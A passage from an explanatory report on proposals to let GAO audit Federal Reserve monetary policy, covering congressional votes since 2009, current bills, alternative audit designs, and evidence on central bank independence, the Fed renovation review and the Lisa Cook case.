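| Publication | One main report; the Fed had named borrowers in December 2010 | Six reports; the Fed published CARES Act loan details during the programs |
| Recurring weaknesses | Missing written procedures; late reviews of contractors | Incomplete written procedures; late reviews of controls |

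The later audits were faster and broader, but they did not repeat all of the earlier tests. In its 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2026 reports, GAO did not set out to check whether the Reserve Banks had chosen contractors competitively. The Fed rewrote its purchasing rules in 2013, but those reports don't show whether the new rules worked in the next emergency.

The Fed also kept some borrowers' names confidential in 2020, again because of the stigma of emergency borrowing. Section 13(3) lets the Board's chair ask that only certain members of Congress see the names, and the chair made that request for three facilities that supported short-term lending markets.

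### How much of the change came from GAO?

The purchasing rules are the change GAO can most plausibly take credit for. The Fed adopted them within about two years of the audit, and they include several of the specific steps GAO had recommended.

Most of the other changes could be explained by something other than GAO's recommendations. Congress ordered the Board to write a rule on emergency lending a year before GAO recommended what to put in it, and GAO, in its own entry, credits the Dodd-Frank Act with the reporting requirements. The CARES Act required the Fed to publish its reports on the facilities that the act supported. The Fed also published reports on the others, which the law did not require.

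The Treasury's investment gave the Fed a reason to estimate losses in 2020 even without GAO's advice, because the Fed and the Treasury had to agree on how much money each facility needed. The Fed had also learned from running the 2008 programs. GAO may still have had some influence, since Fed staff had resisted some loss estimates in 2011. But GAO marks a recommendation as implemented when the Fed has done roughly what GAO asked, whether or not the audit was the reason.

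Only Congress can compel the changes GAO recommends. In December 2020 Congress required by law that the CARES Act facilities end and took back most of the money behind them, and the Fed returned a little over $62 billion to the Treasury. In June 2021 GAO asked about its recommendation on approvals, learned nothing new and left the recommendation open. Congress could settle the matter by amending Section 13(3) to require the Board to state in writing which decisions the Reserve Banks may not make alone.

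## Proposals to extend the audit to monetary policy

Members have introduced a bill to repeal the monetary policy exclusion in every Congress since 2009. The House has passed such a bill twice, but the Senate never has. In 2009, the House also approved similar language as part of a larger financial reform bill.

### The campaign of 2009 and 2010

Ron Paul had wanted to abolish the Fed long before the crisis. In February 2009 he introduced a more modest bill, H.R. 1207, which would have deleted the exclusions and required GAO to finish an audit by the end of 2010. It gained 320 cosponsors, including every House Republican and more than 100 Democrats. Bernie Sanders introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

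H.R. 1207 never left committee, but Paul and Alan Grayson, a Florida Democrat, offered its main provisions as an amendment to the financial reform bill. Melvin Watt, a North Carolina Democrat, wanted a narrower audit that left out monetary policy. The House Financial Services Committee chose the Paul-Grayson version by 43 to 26 in November 2009. Its chairman, Barney Frank, opposed the amendment, although he had endorsed Paul's bill that summer. The House passed the reform bill in December, but Paul voted against it because he disliked other parts.

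In the Senate, Sanders offered his own broad amendment but scaled it back when the White House, the Treasury, the Fed and some senators objected, according to the First Amendment Coalition, a free-speech group. Senators had told him that the original would draw Congress into the Fed's daily monetary operations. Sanders denied this in the debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Restoring American Financial Stability Act of 2010* (2010), but limited the audit to the Fed's emergency actions since the start of the crisis. The new version also required GAO to look into conflicts of interest, which the original would only have allowed. The amendment passed 96 to 0 on May 11, 2010 (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 111th Congress*, 2010).

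David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, supported Sanders's amendment but wanted the audit to cover future actions as well as past ones. He offered the Paul-Grayson language word for word, and the Senate rejected it 62 to 37 the same day (Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00138* gives the same count). ProPublica's *Senate Vote 138* lists the 37 supporters as 30 Republicans, six Democrats and one independent, Sanders.

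Vitter's amendment made some concessions to the Fed. It would have barred GAO from auditing unreleased transcripts or minutes of Board and FOMC meetings, and made it wait 180 days before releasing records of individual market actions. But Vitter misdescribed parts of it. He told the Senate that GAO would still be unable to review discount window loans, open market operations or dealings with foreign governments, although the amendment deleted the sentence that imposes those limits. He also said that an audit of an interest-rate change would not come out for half a year, although the amendment delayed only the release of records, not GAO's conclusions.

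Campaign for Liberty, an advocacy group that Paul founded, complained in *Full Fed audit amendment voted down in Senate* (2010) that Sanders's version was "no substitute for a complete and thorough audit." The Washington Times (2010) reported that Sanders himself expected voters to demand more oversight once they saw the results. The final Dodd-Frank Act contained his one-time audit and the limited permanent power in subsection (f).

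### The votes since 2012

The table shows how far the proposal got in each Congress.

| Congress | House cosponsors | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2010 | 320 | House passed similar language; Senate rejected it, 37–62 |
| 2011–2012 | 274 | House passed the bill, 327–98 |
| 2013–2014 | 228 | House passed the bill, 333–92 |
| 2015–2016 | 201 | Senate procedural vote failed, 53–44 |
| 2017–2018 | 114 | No floor vote |
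| 2019–2020 | 102 | No floor vote |
| 2021–2022 | 57 | No floor vote |
| 2023–2024 | 72 | No floor vote |
| 2025–2026 | 46 | Senate committee hearing |

In the Senate, the proposal came closest to advancing in January 2016, when Rand Paul, a Kentucky senator and Ron Paul's son, won 53 of the 60 votes he needed to move toward taking up his bill, with 44 against (Senate Democrats, *Wrap Up for Tuesday, January 12, 2016*, 2016). Senators never voted on the bill itself. *Find Out If Your Senators Voted to Audit the Fed* (Wegmann, 2016) incorrectly reported that the bill would have empowered GAO to audit the Fed for the first time. GAO had already had the power to audit the Fed for almost four decades.

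The number of cosponsors has fallen steeply, and support has become more partisan. All 38 original cosponsors of the current House bill are Republicans. But cosponsor counts do not reliably predict votes. In 2014, about a hundred more members voted for the bill than had cosponsored it.

### What the current bills would do

Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, introduced H.R. 24 on January 3, 2025. Rand Paul introduced S. 2327 on July 17, with six Republican cosponsors. The texts, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Reserve Transparency Act of 2025* (2025) and the U.S. Senate's *Federal Reserve Transparency Act of 2025* (2025), are almost identical. Each has four main parts:

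- GAO must complete an audit of the Board and the Reserve Banks within 12 months of enactment, regardless of section 714 or any other law.
- GAO must report to Congress within 90 days of finishing, with its findings, conclusions and any recommendations. Any member who asks may have the report.
- The bill deletes the second sentence of section 714(b), which contains all four exclusions.
- It also deletes subsection (f), with its list of permitted purposes and its rules on withholding borrowers' names. Other confidentiality rules in section 714 and the Federal Reserve Act would remain.

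Neither bill contains the 180-day delay or the protection for unreleased transcripts. The current proposal is therefore broader than the one the Senate rejected in 2010.

The bills also don't state what the audit should find out. In 2010 Congress gave GAO five purposes for its audit, from accounting controls to conflicts of interest. Under H.R. 24, GAO would have to set its own objectives and choose criteria for judging interest-rate decisions. The obvious criteria are the goals Congress has set for monetary policy (maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates), but these are goals for the economy and give an auditor little help in deciding whether the FOMC should have raised rates in a particular month.

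In December 2025, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which Paul chaired, held a hearing that mainly concerned the interest the Fed pays banks on their reserves, not the audit. Congress Docket's *Federal Reserve Transparency Act of 2025* (2025), a page on a legislative tracking site, lists it as a December 11 hearing on S. 2327. The committee titled the hearing *The Fed's Big Bank Welfare Program* (2025).

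As of June 2026, Congress Docket showed no later action on the Senate bill and none on H.R. 24 since its introduction. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Paul will then have less control over hearings. In November 2026 he announced that he would become ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, on a different committee (Office of Senator Rand Paul's *Dr. Rand Paul’s Statement on Becoming Ranking Member of the HELP Committee* (2026)).

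### One audit, then a permanent power

The repeal matters more than the 12-month audit, which gets most of the attention. GAO would do that audit only once, but the repeal would let it audit monetary policy again in any later year without another vote in Congress.

GAO gives priority to work that a law requires. It also takes requests from congressional leaders and from the chairs and ranking members of committees, so both parties can ask for audits. Other members may ask too, but GAO puts their requests last. The Comptroller General can also start an audit without a request.

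Suppose the FOMC raised its target rate in February. Under current law, a congressional committee chair who thought this was a mistake could question the Fed's chair at a hearing. After repeal, the committee chair could also ask GAO in March to review the decision, including the staff's advice and the FOMC's private discussions. A ranking member from the other party could ask GAO to review why the FOMC had not raised the rate sooner.

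In 2014 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, projected that that year's bill would increase GAO's spending by $5 million over five years. This covered the first audit and the periodic work the office expected members of Congress to request. The sum is small for an audit of this size, which suggests that the office did not expect GAO to review every rate decision.

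Repealing the exclusions would make the choice of Comptroller General more important, because GAO's head decides how to carry out an audit that a committee chair has requested. The post has been vacant since Gene Dodaro's term ended in late 2025, and an acting head is running the agency. The president nominates a successor after a congressional commission recommends candidates, and the Senate confirms the nominee for a 15-year term. *Congress Can't Let the President Muzzle Its Watchdog*, a November 2026 opinion piece in The Contrarian, warned that Rand Paul might rush through a nominee loyal to the president.

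### The supporters' case

The Constitution gives Congress the power to coin money and regulate its value, and Congress has delegated much of that power to the Fed. Supporters of an audit argue that Congress should therefore be able to find out how the Fed is using it. *Risch, Paul Introduce Bill to Audit the Fed* (2025), from the Office of Senator Jim Risch, quotes Rand Paul as saying that Congress must "stop shirking its duty".

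Salter (2026), in *Cook Case Tests The Limits Of Fed Independence*, makes a libertarian version of this argument. He cites the economist Milton Friedman, who objected that an independent central bank gives great power to a few people while spreading out the responsibility for its use, so that nobody has to answer for failed policy. Salter writes about whether the president may dismiss a Fed governor, and he wants officials who use executive power to answer to the president. An audit is a much milder remedy, because GAO reports to Congress and can't dismiss anyone or change an interest rate. This is probably the supporters' best answer to the charge that they want politicians to set rates.

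Supporters also point to the Fed's record. After the pandemic, the United States had its worst inflation in four decades. Salter notes that inflation was still above the Fed's target five years later and that no official had lost a job over it. Senator Rick Scott of Florida made similar complaints about inflation and the growth of the Fed's balance sheet in *Sens. Rick Scott, Rand Paul Lead Effort to Audit the Fed* (2025), published by his office.

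A GAO audit could show what the Fed's staff had forecast about inflation in 2021, how wrong the forecasts were, and whether the FOMC changed its methods afterward. Some of this becomes public without an audit, because the FOMC publishes transcripts of its meetings after about five years. In 2004 Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chairman, worried that if the Fed explained the arguments for and against a policy, it might "lose control of a process that only we fully understand". Vitter read this remark to the Senate in 2010. It was a good example of the attitude he was complaining about, but he had it because the Fed had released the record without an audit.

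The argument about the balance sheet is partly about accounting. If the New York Fed pays $100 for a bond and interest rates rise, its market price might fall to $85. The Fed's main accounts would still show about $100, since it may hold the bond until the Treasury repays it. R Street Institute's *Ron and Rand Paul* quotes an op-ed in which the two Pauls cited Alex Pollock, a former head of the Federal Home Loan Bank of Chicago. Pollock estimated that the Fed would probably be "hugely insolvent" if it valued its assets at market prices.

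Citizens Against Government Waste's *Auditing the Federal Reserve* adds that the Fed's outside auditor may not evaluate the values the Fed assigns to its assets. This overstates the problem, because the auditor does test account balances, though against accounting principles that the Board has set. An outside review of those principles would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the Fed was about to fail, because a central bank can create money to pay debts in its own currency. In practice, a loss means the Fed pays the Treasury less, or nothing for several years.

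### Labor and the question of who benefits

Much of the early support came from the left. In 2009 a group of economists, writers and union leaders urged Barney Frank to pass Paul's bill and reject Watt's. The group included the leaders of the AFL–CIO, the largest American union federation, and of the service employees' and steelworkers' unions.

Unions have their own reasons to care about monetary policy. When the FOMC raises interest rates to slow inflation, companies borrow and hire less, and some workers lose their jobs. Bondholders gain because lower inflation preserves more of the value of their interest payments. Reasonable people can still favor the increase despite these unequal effects, but commercial banks elect most of the directors of every Reserve Bank. The Roosevelt Institute's *How to Hold the Federal Reserve Accountable to the Public Interest* makes a progressive case for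 more transparency and stronger congressional oversight of monetary policy.

In 2010, Sanders focused more on conflicts of interest. He wanted to know why the head of Goldman Sachs had attended a meeting at the New York Fed when the government decided to rescue AIG. Goldman later received $13 billion through that rescue. This is a serious question, but it doesn't require an audit of monetary policy, since GAO examined conflicts in the emergency programs in 2011 while the exclusions remained in force for everything else. The better argument for repealing the exclusions concerns ordinary bond purchases from dealers. Subsection (f) lets GAO check many of these for favoritism, but it doesn't list conflicts of interest among the permitted purposes.

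The dispute over interest on reserves shows what a wider audit might contribute. In October 2025, Rand Paul tried to end these payments and similar ones to other lenders. His office said in *Dr. Rand Paul’s End the Fed’s Big Bank Bailout Act* (2025) that they had cost taxpayers more than half a trillion dollars in five years. Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on Paul's committee, answered in *Ranking Member Peters Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2025) that ending them would save nothing, because banks would move the money into Treasury securities, on which the government also pays interest. He also argued that the Fed would lose its means of keeping rates from falling too far.

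An auditor could identify which banks received the Fed's interest payments on reserves and estimate what the government would have paid on the Treasury securities instead. GAO appears unable to do this today because the law bars it from auditing monetary policy matters, which include banks' reserves and interest on deposits. Whether the Fed should control interest rates this way would still be a policy question.

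### Better oversight or no Fed at all

Supporters of an audit disagree about what should happen afterward. Massie, the sponsor of H.R. 24, also introduced a bill in 2025 to abolish the Board and the Reserve Banks, and Senator Mike Lee of Utah sponsored a similar one. Coin World's *Lawmakers call for an end to the Federal Reserve System* (2025) traces that proposal to a bill Ron Paul introduced in 1999. For these members, an audit is a step toward abolition, or at least a second-best result.

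Others want to keep the Fed but limit its powers, as Rand Paul's amendment on interest payments would have done. Matt Stoller of the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, has argued that elected leaders should control the Fed, according to PYMNTS's *GOP Lawmakers Push for New Fed-Treasury Accord* (2026). In 2010, Sanders asked only for the borrowers' names, an audit of the emergency programs and an investigation of conflicts of interest. He told the Senate that he had never intended to involve Congress in daily monetary policy.

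A vote for an audit does not show whether a member wants better oversight or a weaker Fed. The 333 House members who voted for the 2014 bill can't all have wanted to abolish the Fed, and it would be unfair to dismiss their arguments because Massie does. The difference matters when Congress drafts a bill, because a member who wants better oversight can accept a delay or some protection for private discussions, while one who wants to weaken the Fed has little reason to.

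### Intermediate designs

Congress could widen the audit without removing every limit. The table shows how each design would affect the four exclusions. A delayed audit or an operations audit could be written in different ways, and the table shows one version of each.

| Design | Foreign transactions | Monetary policy matters | FOMC-directed transactions | Internal communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
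| H.R. 24 and S. 2327 | Lifted | Lifted | Lifted | Lifted |
| Paul-Grayson and Vitter | Lifted | Lifted | Lifted | Lifted, except unreleased transcripts and minutes |
| Audit after five years | Lifted for old transactions | Lifted for old decisions | Lifted for old transactions | Lifted for old records |
| Operations audit | Kept | Lifted for operations, kept for rate decisions | Lifted | Lifted for operations |
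| Comparison with a policy rule | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

**Delay.** Vitter's 180-day delay would have postponed publication but not GAO's access. A longer delay could bar GAO from reviewing a decision until several years after it was made. Five years would fit well with the FOMC's practice of releasing transcripts after about five years. Under that rule, GAO could have begun examining in 2026 why the Fed kept interest rates near zero through 2021 while inflation rose. An audit that late could hardly put pressure on the original decision, but it would also come too late to hold some people to account. Jerome Powell, who chaired the Fed in 2021, was no longer chair by the summer of 2026.

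Watt's proposal would have let GAO audit the Fed's balance sheet but not monetary policy. But the Fed carries out monetary policy largely by changing its balance sheet, so an audit that excluded monetary policy operations would cover very little of the balance sheet, according to Bowsher's 1993 figures.

The design would require Congress to lift the exclusion for FOMC-directed transactions and remove discount window and open market operations from the list of monetary policy matters. GAO could then review how the New York Fed carried out a bond purchase, but not whether the FOMC should have ordered it. Staats suggested a similar compromise in 1975. Subsection (f) already allows some of this review, and Congress could expand it by adding efficiency and conflicts of interest to that subsection's list.

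**A policy rule.** A monetary policy rule is a formula that turns economic data into a suggested interest rate. The best known is the Taylor rule, which the economist John Taylor published in 1993. One version is:

*Suggested rate = neutral real rate + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − target) + 0.5 × output gap*

The neutral real rate is the interest rate, after inflation, that neither speeds up nor slows the economy. The output gap is the percentage by which output is above or below what the economy can sustain. With inflation at 3 percent, a target of 2 percent, no output gap and a neutral real rate of 1 percent, the rule gives an interest rate of 1 + 3 + 0.5, or 4.5 percent.

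The Cato Institute's *Make the Fed's Report to Congress Worth Reading* proposes that Congress require the Fed to publish the results of at least two interest-rate rules in its twice-yearly report. The Fed would choose the rules but would have to explain any change to them and any gap between their results and its actual rate. In its July 2026 report, the Fed acknowledged that the rules it tracks produced a rate slightly above its target range, but it gave no specific reason for the difference. Three FOMC members dissented later that month in favor of an increase, and in September the committee raised the range to 3.75–4 percent.

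Such a requirement would produce the kind of written reason GAO had looked for in 2011. Congress would not have to lift any of the exclusions, because the Fed would do the reporting. Congress would have to lift part of the exclusion for monetary policy matters if it wanted GAO to check the Fed's explanations.

A rule is still a weak criterion for an audit because it depends on the neutral rate, which nobody can observe directly and economists disagree about. In the example, the rule suggests 4.5 percent if the neutral rate is 1 percent, but 5.5 percent if it is 2 percent. If the Fed had set its rate at 4.5 percent, an auditor could report either that it had followed the rule exactly or that it had missed by a full percentage point.

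## Would auditing monetary policy weaken the Fed's independence?

Ben Bernanke, Janet Yellen and Jerome Powell, who chaired the Fed in turn from 2006 to May 2026, all opposed letting GAO review interest-rate decisions. They argued that officials would set rates differently if they expected a review, and that investors would lose confidence in the Fed as a result. Research supports the idea that political pressure can cause inflation, but it deals mostly with pressure from presidents and governments, and nobody has yet observed a GAO audit of monetary policy.

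### The Fed's argument, step by step

Central bank independence means freedom to set monetary policy without instructions or reprisals from elected officials. The Fed is only partly independent, because Congress chooses its goals and can change the law. According to Brookings' *Effective Public Management* (2016), the Fed is inevitably a political institution even when its decisions are not partisan, because its chair has to build support inside and outside the FOMC.

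The usual argument for the Fed's independence is that the benefits of lower interest rates come before the harm. A cut in the spring may create jobs before a November election, while the extra inflation arrives the following year, so a politician facing that election has a reason to want the cut anyway.

In July 2009, Bernanke (2009) told a Senate committee that "reviews or the threat of reviews" could look like attempts to influence the Fed's decisions, because members of Congress can ask GAO to conduct them. Yellen (2015) wrote to House leaders that a bill they were considering would lead to "real-time second guessing of policy decisions", increase fear of inflation and raise market interest rates. In his speech *"Audit the Fed" and Other Proposals*, Powell (2015), then a Fed governor, added that GAO could end up "recommending its own course for monetary policy".

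Together, their warnings describe a chain of events:

1. The FOMC raises its interest rate, and a committee chair who dislikes the increase asks GAO to review it.
2. FOMC members come to expect such requests and speak less freely at meetings.
3. Some members put off the next increase to avoid another review.
4. Investors notice, expect more inflation and demand higher interest on long-term bonds.

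The Fed is warning that an audit meant to keep interest rates low could raise some of them. If investors expect inflation to be a quarter of a percentage point higher, they will want roughly a quarter point more in interest, or $2.5 billion a year on $1 trillion of new Treasury borrowing.

### The timing of a review

A legislator could plausibly request a review out of anger at a rate increase, but GAO would be unlikely to finish it in "real time". GAO took about 11 months to complete its 2011 audit and about two months to complete its report on the 2023 lending program. The FOMC meets eight times a year, so it would usually make at least one more decision before even a fast report came out. But the congressional committee chair could announce the request on the day of the increase, and FOMC members would know about it at their next meeting.

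Members of Congress can already put pressure on the Fed without GAO. The Fed's chair testifies before committees of both chambers twice a year and, as Powell noted, takes questions on almost anything. At Yellen's Senate hearing in February 2015, Fortune (2015) saw little appetite for involving Congress in interest-rate decisions and more general unhappiness about who holds power within the Fed. Yellen told the senators, "I strongly oppose 'Audit the Fed'" (AFP, *Yellen says ‘audit’ bill would politicise Fed*, 2015). Still, a single committee chair with strong views would be enough to start a GAO review.

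Congress could prevent reviews from being used to punish a particular FOMC decision by fixing their dates in advance. Andrew Levin, a Dartmouth College economist who spent many years on the Fed's staff, opposed the Audit the Fed bills but proposed an annual review, according to Marketplace's *A different take on ‘Audit the Fed’* (2016). Annual reviews could still influence decisions, though, because FOMC members would know one was coming.

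Sweden has gone further. Since the mid-2000s, its parliament's finance committee has hired outside economists about every five years to evaluate the central bank's past monetary policy. The evaluators judge the decisions themselves, which is more than most Audit the Fed supporters say they want. But they are not government auditors, and no legislator can order an evaluation right after a rate increase.

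The Fed's argument also assumes that legislators would push for lower rates, but many audit supporters have wanted higher ones. In 2009 Ron Paul complained that rates were artificially low, so a review at his request would more likely have pushed them up. Yellen's letter has a similar problem. The bill she opposed, the Fed Oversight Reform and Modernization Act, would have had GAO check whether the FOMC was following a policy rule and review monetary policy whenever it was not. According to research by Fed economists that Yellen cited, following the bill's reference rule after the crisis would have left inflation somewhat below zero and unemployment above 6 percent. If so, investors in 2015 had little reason to expect more inflation from that part of the bill. Her warning applies better to the bill's separate provision for GAO reviews at any time, which a future Congress might use to demand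 lower rates.

### GAO cannot overrule the Fed

Bernanke and Ron Paul argued about this at a House hearing in July 2009, according to the congressional transcript. Bernanke asked whether people would see it as interference if someone in Congress asked GAO to audit a Fed decision to raise rates. Paul replied, "This is just reviewing it. And you can do what you want." He also said that pressure already existed, since a Fed chair hoping for reappointment had reason to please the president.

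Paul was right about GAO's legal powers, but his answer does not address the threat of a review. GAO publicly lists recommendations that an agency has not carried out, and it still lists its 2011 recommendation on approvals. If GAO recommended that the FOMC give more weight to unemployment, and the FOMC disagreed, critics could cite an "open" recommendation from a respected auditor at every hearing. The FOMC could ignore them, but doing so would hurt it politically.

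GAO could avoid much of this if it examined how the FOMC reaches decisions but did not recommend an interest rate. It took that approach to the Fed's conflict-of-interest waivers in 2011. The current bills would leave the choice to GAO.

Supporters also point out that GAO audits other agencies with sensitive work, such as the Defense Department. It even audits the Fed's supervision of banks, where a careless disclosure could start a run. This shows that GAO can be trusted with secrets, but the Fed is also concerned about political pressure. Congress deliberately separated interest-rate decisions from politics, and an audit could weaken that separation. A Pentagon audit does not raise this problem because the president already directs defense policy and Congress votes on the defense budget every year.

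Powell doubted that such an audit would achieve much in any case. The FOMC announces its decisions immediately, and analysts scrutinize them the same day. He added that the effects of a decision are often clear only years later. That is a good argument against a quick review but supports a late one. An auditor who waited five years could see both the staff's private forecasts and what happened.

### Would FOMC members speak less freely?

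According to MarketWatch, Elijah Cummings, a Democratic congressman from Maryland, argued that FOMC members would be less candid if they knew their words might become public. The FOMC already publishes minutes three weeks after each meeting, mostly without identifying who held which view, and releases full transcripts after about five years. Under the current bills, GAO could learn within months what each member had said.

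Alvarez (2009), the Fed's general counsel, testified in *Federal Reserve Transparency* that members would hold back if they expected "early publication and analyses" of their discussions. Most of this objection would disappear if Congress kept GAO from reviewing a meeting until its transcript was public.

The best evidence on candor comes from 1993, when the Fed acknowledged, under pressure from House Banking Committee chairman Henry González, that its staff had kept transcripts of past FOMC meetings. Most members had not known the transcripts existed. The Fed then agreed to publish them after five years, so from late 1993 members knew that everything they said would eventually become public.

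Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat studied the effect in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018). They used software to sort members' statements by topic in transcripts from 1987 to 2006, then compared how newer and more experienced members changed after 1993, on the theory that newcomers had more to gain from impressing outsiders. The newcomers came better prepared and used more data when they discussed the economy, but they took less part in the back-and-forth over policy. The researchers' measure of members' influence on one another suggested that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the harm from less debate.

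Ellen Meade and David Stasavage reached a less favorable conclusion in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), finding that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals after 1993. The two studies are compatible because members can prepare better and still voice less disagreement.

Both studies concern disclosure, which the Congressional Research Service distinguishes from oversight. Disclosure gives the public the Fed's own information, while oversight means that someone independent evaluates it. A member may object much more to an auditor judging a decision within months than to a historian reading the transcript five years later. The 1993 change therefore shows that FOMC members react to an audience, but not how strongly they would react to GAO.

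### Does political pressure cause inflation?

The best-known evidence for central bank independence comes from *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers. They scored central banks in 16 industrial countries on legal independence and compared the scores with average inflation from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 percent a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 percent in Spain and New Zealand, which ranked near the bottom. Growth and unemployment showed no clear relationship with independence, so low inflation did not seem to require slower growth or higher unemployment.

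Such a comparison cannot show that independence caused the low inflation. The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that countries with strong opposition to inflation, especially from their banks, tend to both keep inflation low and create independent central banks. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron's *Why Does Inflation Differ Across Countries?* (1997) examined 62 countries from 1973 to 1994 and found that independence explained little of the variation in inflation after accounting for other differences, such as openness to trade.

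Later work has partly restored the original finding. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, studied 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found lower inflation where the law gave the central bank more independence. They also found a stronger effect in more democratic countries, which is plausible because legal guarantees protect a central bank less where the government can ignore the law.

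This research provides little evidence about the effects of a GAO audit. The independence scores that Alesina and Summers used depend on questions such as who appoints the central bank's leaders and whether the government has the final say on policy. An audit of interest-rate decisions would not change those answers, so the Fed's score would stay the same whether or not the Fed is right that an audit would weaken its independence.

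For *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), Thomas Drechsel used presidential archives to document more than 800 personal contacts between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had about 160, while Bill Clinton had six. Nixon repeatedly told the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, that he wanted easier credit before the 1972 election, and Drechsel used that episode to distinguish pressure from ordinary contact. His working paper estimates that half of Nixon's level of pressure, sustained for six months, eventually raised prices by more than 8 percent, with little sign of any gain in output.

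This is better evidence for the Fed than the comparisons between countries, because it concerns the Fed and does not rely on legal scores. But one president's behavior heavily influences the estimate, which also depends on how well the method separates pressure from everything else happening in the 1970s. Unlike GAO, a president can choose the Fed's next chair. Nixon also pressed Burns in private, while GAO reports are generally public, so an audit might even have exposed the pressure.

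### How would investors react?

In *Threats to Central Bank Independence*, Francesco Bianchi and his co-authors (2023) measured how investors reacted to Donald Trump's Twitter posts criticizing the Fed during his first term. They compared prices just before and after each post for contracts that pay according to the Fed's future interest rate. On average, investors lowered their forecast of the rate. An earlier version of the study put the total effect at about a tenth of a percentage point.

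So investors believed that political criticism could influence the Fed. But long-term Treasury yields fell after the posts, whereas by the Fed's argument a loss of independence would raise them. Investors seem to have expected lower short-term rates without enough extra inflation to offset them. Inflation was low at the time, and no single post changed the Fed's position much. Investors might react differently to a law, or to pressure when inflation was already high. The study covers public criticism by a president, and a request from a committee chair would probably get less attention.

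In 2009 Alvarez also opposed GAO audits of the discount window and of emergency facilities open to many borrowers, saying they could make banks even more afraid of the stigma of borrowing and so make these programs less effective. Congress allowed such audits the next year. When GAO began auditing the pandemic facilities in March 2020, credit markets still recovered within months. Some facilities had few borrowers, but banks and local governments blamed the facilities' terms rather than GAO's audits.

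The audits of the Fed's emergency programs are a weak test of whether auditing monetary policy would weaken its independence, because Congress limited the audits' purposes and delayed the release of borrowers' names. Still, the Fed had warned of damage from extending GAO's powers, and no obvious damage followed. That is a reason to treat its warnings about monetary policy audits with some caution, particularly if Congress again included limits.

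### The headquarters renovation

In 2025 and 2026 the Fed came under heavy political pressure over an ordinary subject for an audit, the cost of a building project. The Board was renovating its two historic office buildings in Washington. Its approved budget for the work rose from $1.317 billion in February 2020 to $2.381 billion in December 2024, according to Federal Reserve OIG's *Evaluation of the Eccles-1951 Renovation Project Management and Construction Costs* (2026). (OIG is the Office of Inspector General.)

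Trump wanted the Fed to cut interest rates and repeatedly attacked Powell for not doing so. Powell testified about the renovation to a Senate committee in June 2025. In July, as criticism also grew in Congress, he asked the inspector general, Michael Horowitz, to review the project. That month Trump toured the site with Powell, who corrected the president's cost figure in front of television cameras.

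On January 11, 2026, Powell announced that the Justice Department had issued subpoenas in advance of a possible criminal indictment (Capps, 2026, *Why the Renovation of Federal Reserve Headquarters Costs $2.5 Billion*). The investigation concerned his testimony. A federal court later threw out the subpoenas, finding that they were a pretext to make Powell vote for lower rates or resign, according to CBS News' *Fed watchdog finds no laws broken in $2.5 billion Fed renovations*. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, had refused to vote for any new Fed chair until the investigation ended. Prosecutors closed it on April 24, and Kevin Warsh replaced Powell as chair in May.

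Horowitz published his findings on September 30, 2026. He found no reasonable grounds to believe that anyone had committed a federal crime, and no administrative misconduct. But he found serious management failures:

- The Board did not get a cost estimate for the whole project from its construction manager until almost four years after awarding the contract.
- It never agreed on a guaranteed maximum price, which could have made the contractor bear some of the cost increases.
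- It awarded the work in dozens of separate packages. Those for mechanical, electrical and plumbing work exceeded a March 2022 estimate by almost $500 million, and the Board did not ask its outside adviser to check them.
- Its quarterly progress reports repeatedly described the project as "on track" without a fixed budget or schedule to compare it with.

Reuters' *Fed watchdog finds deficiencies but no misconduct in Powell-era project* reports that Horowitz concluded marble, water features and a garden terrace did not contribute materially to the overrun, which Trump's allies had blamed on luxury features. Inflation contributed, but costs had risen faster than inflation. Horowitz made seven recommendations.

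The inspector general's office raised part of the problem long before the political dispute. *The Board Can Improve the Management of Its Renovation Projects* (Federal Reserve OIG, March 2021) reported that the Board had hired architects and engineers before deciding how to govern the project. The criticism is therefore difficult to dismiss as an invention of the White House.

Warsh promised to follow the recommendations and hire an independent auditor to check all the costs so far. *Fed's Warsh cracks down on HQ renovation, taps GSA to lead* (Revell, 2026) reported on October 1 that he also put the General Services Administration, the executive agency that manages federal buildings, in charge of the project. This may well be an improvement, but it also gives an agency under the president's control a minor part in running the Fed's affairs, unrelated to interest rates.

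The criminal case may not be over. Jeanine Pirro, the U.S. attorney whose office issued the subpoenas, had said she would wait for Horowitz's report before deciding on further action. Her office was reviewing it at the end of September, according to *Fed watchdog finds no crimes in $2.4B building renovation, only mismanagement* (Rugaber, 2026). Powell's term as a governor runs until January 2028, and he has said he will stay at least until he is convinced the investigation has ended.

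### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

Trump also became the first president to try to remove a Fed governor. In August 2025 he announced that he was firing Lisa Cook, one of the Board's seven members, over allegations that she had misdescribed homes in mortgage applications before she joined the Fed. Cook denied the allegations and said that he wanted her out because of her votes on interest rates.

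On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that Cook could stay in office while her lawsuit continues. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the president can remove governors only for cause and that Trump had not given Cook the procedural protections the law required, according to Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026). The Court sent the question of whether the allegations were true back to the lower courts, and at the end of September Trump was still trying to remove her.

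On the same day, the Court overturned a 1935 precedent and let presidents dismiss the heads of other independent agencies at will. Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now*, described the Fed as the one important exception. WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026) explained that Roberts justified the exception by citing the Fed's unusual structure and its resemblance to the first national banks of the United States.

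### Pressure with and without an audit

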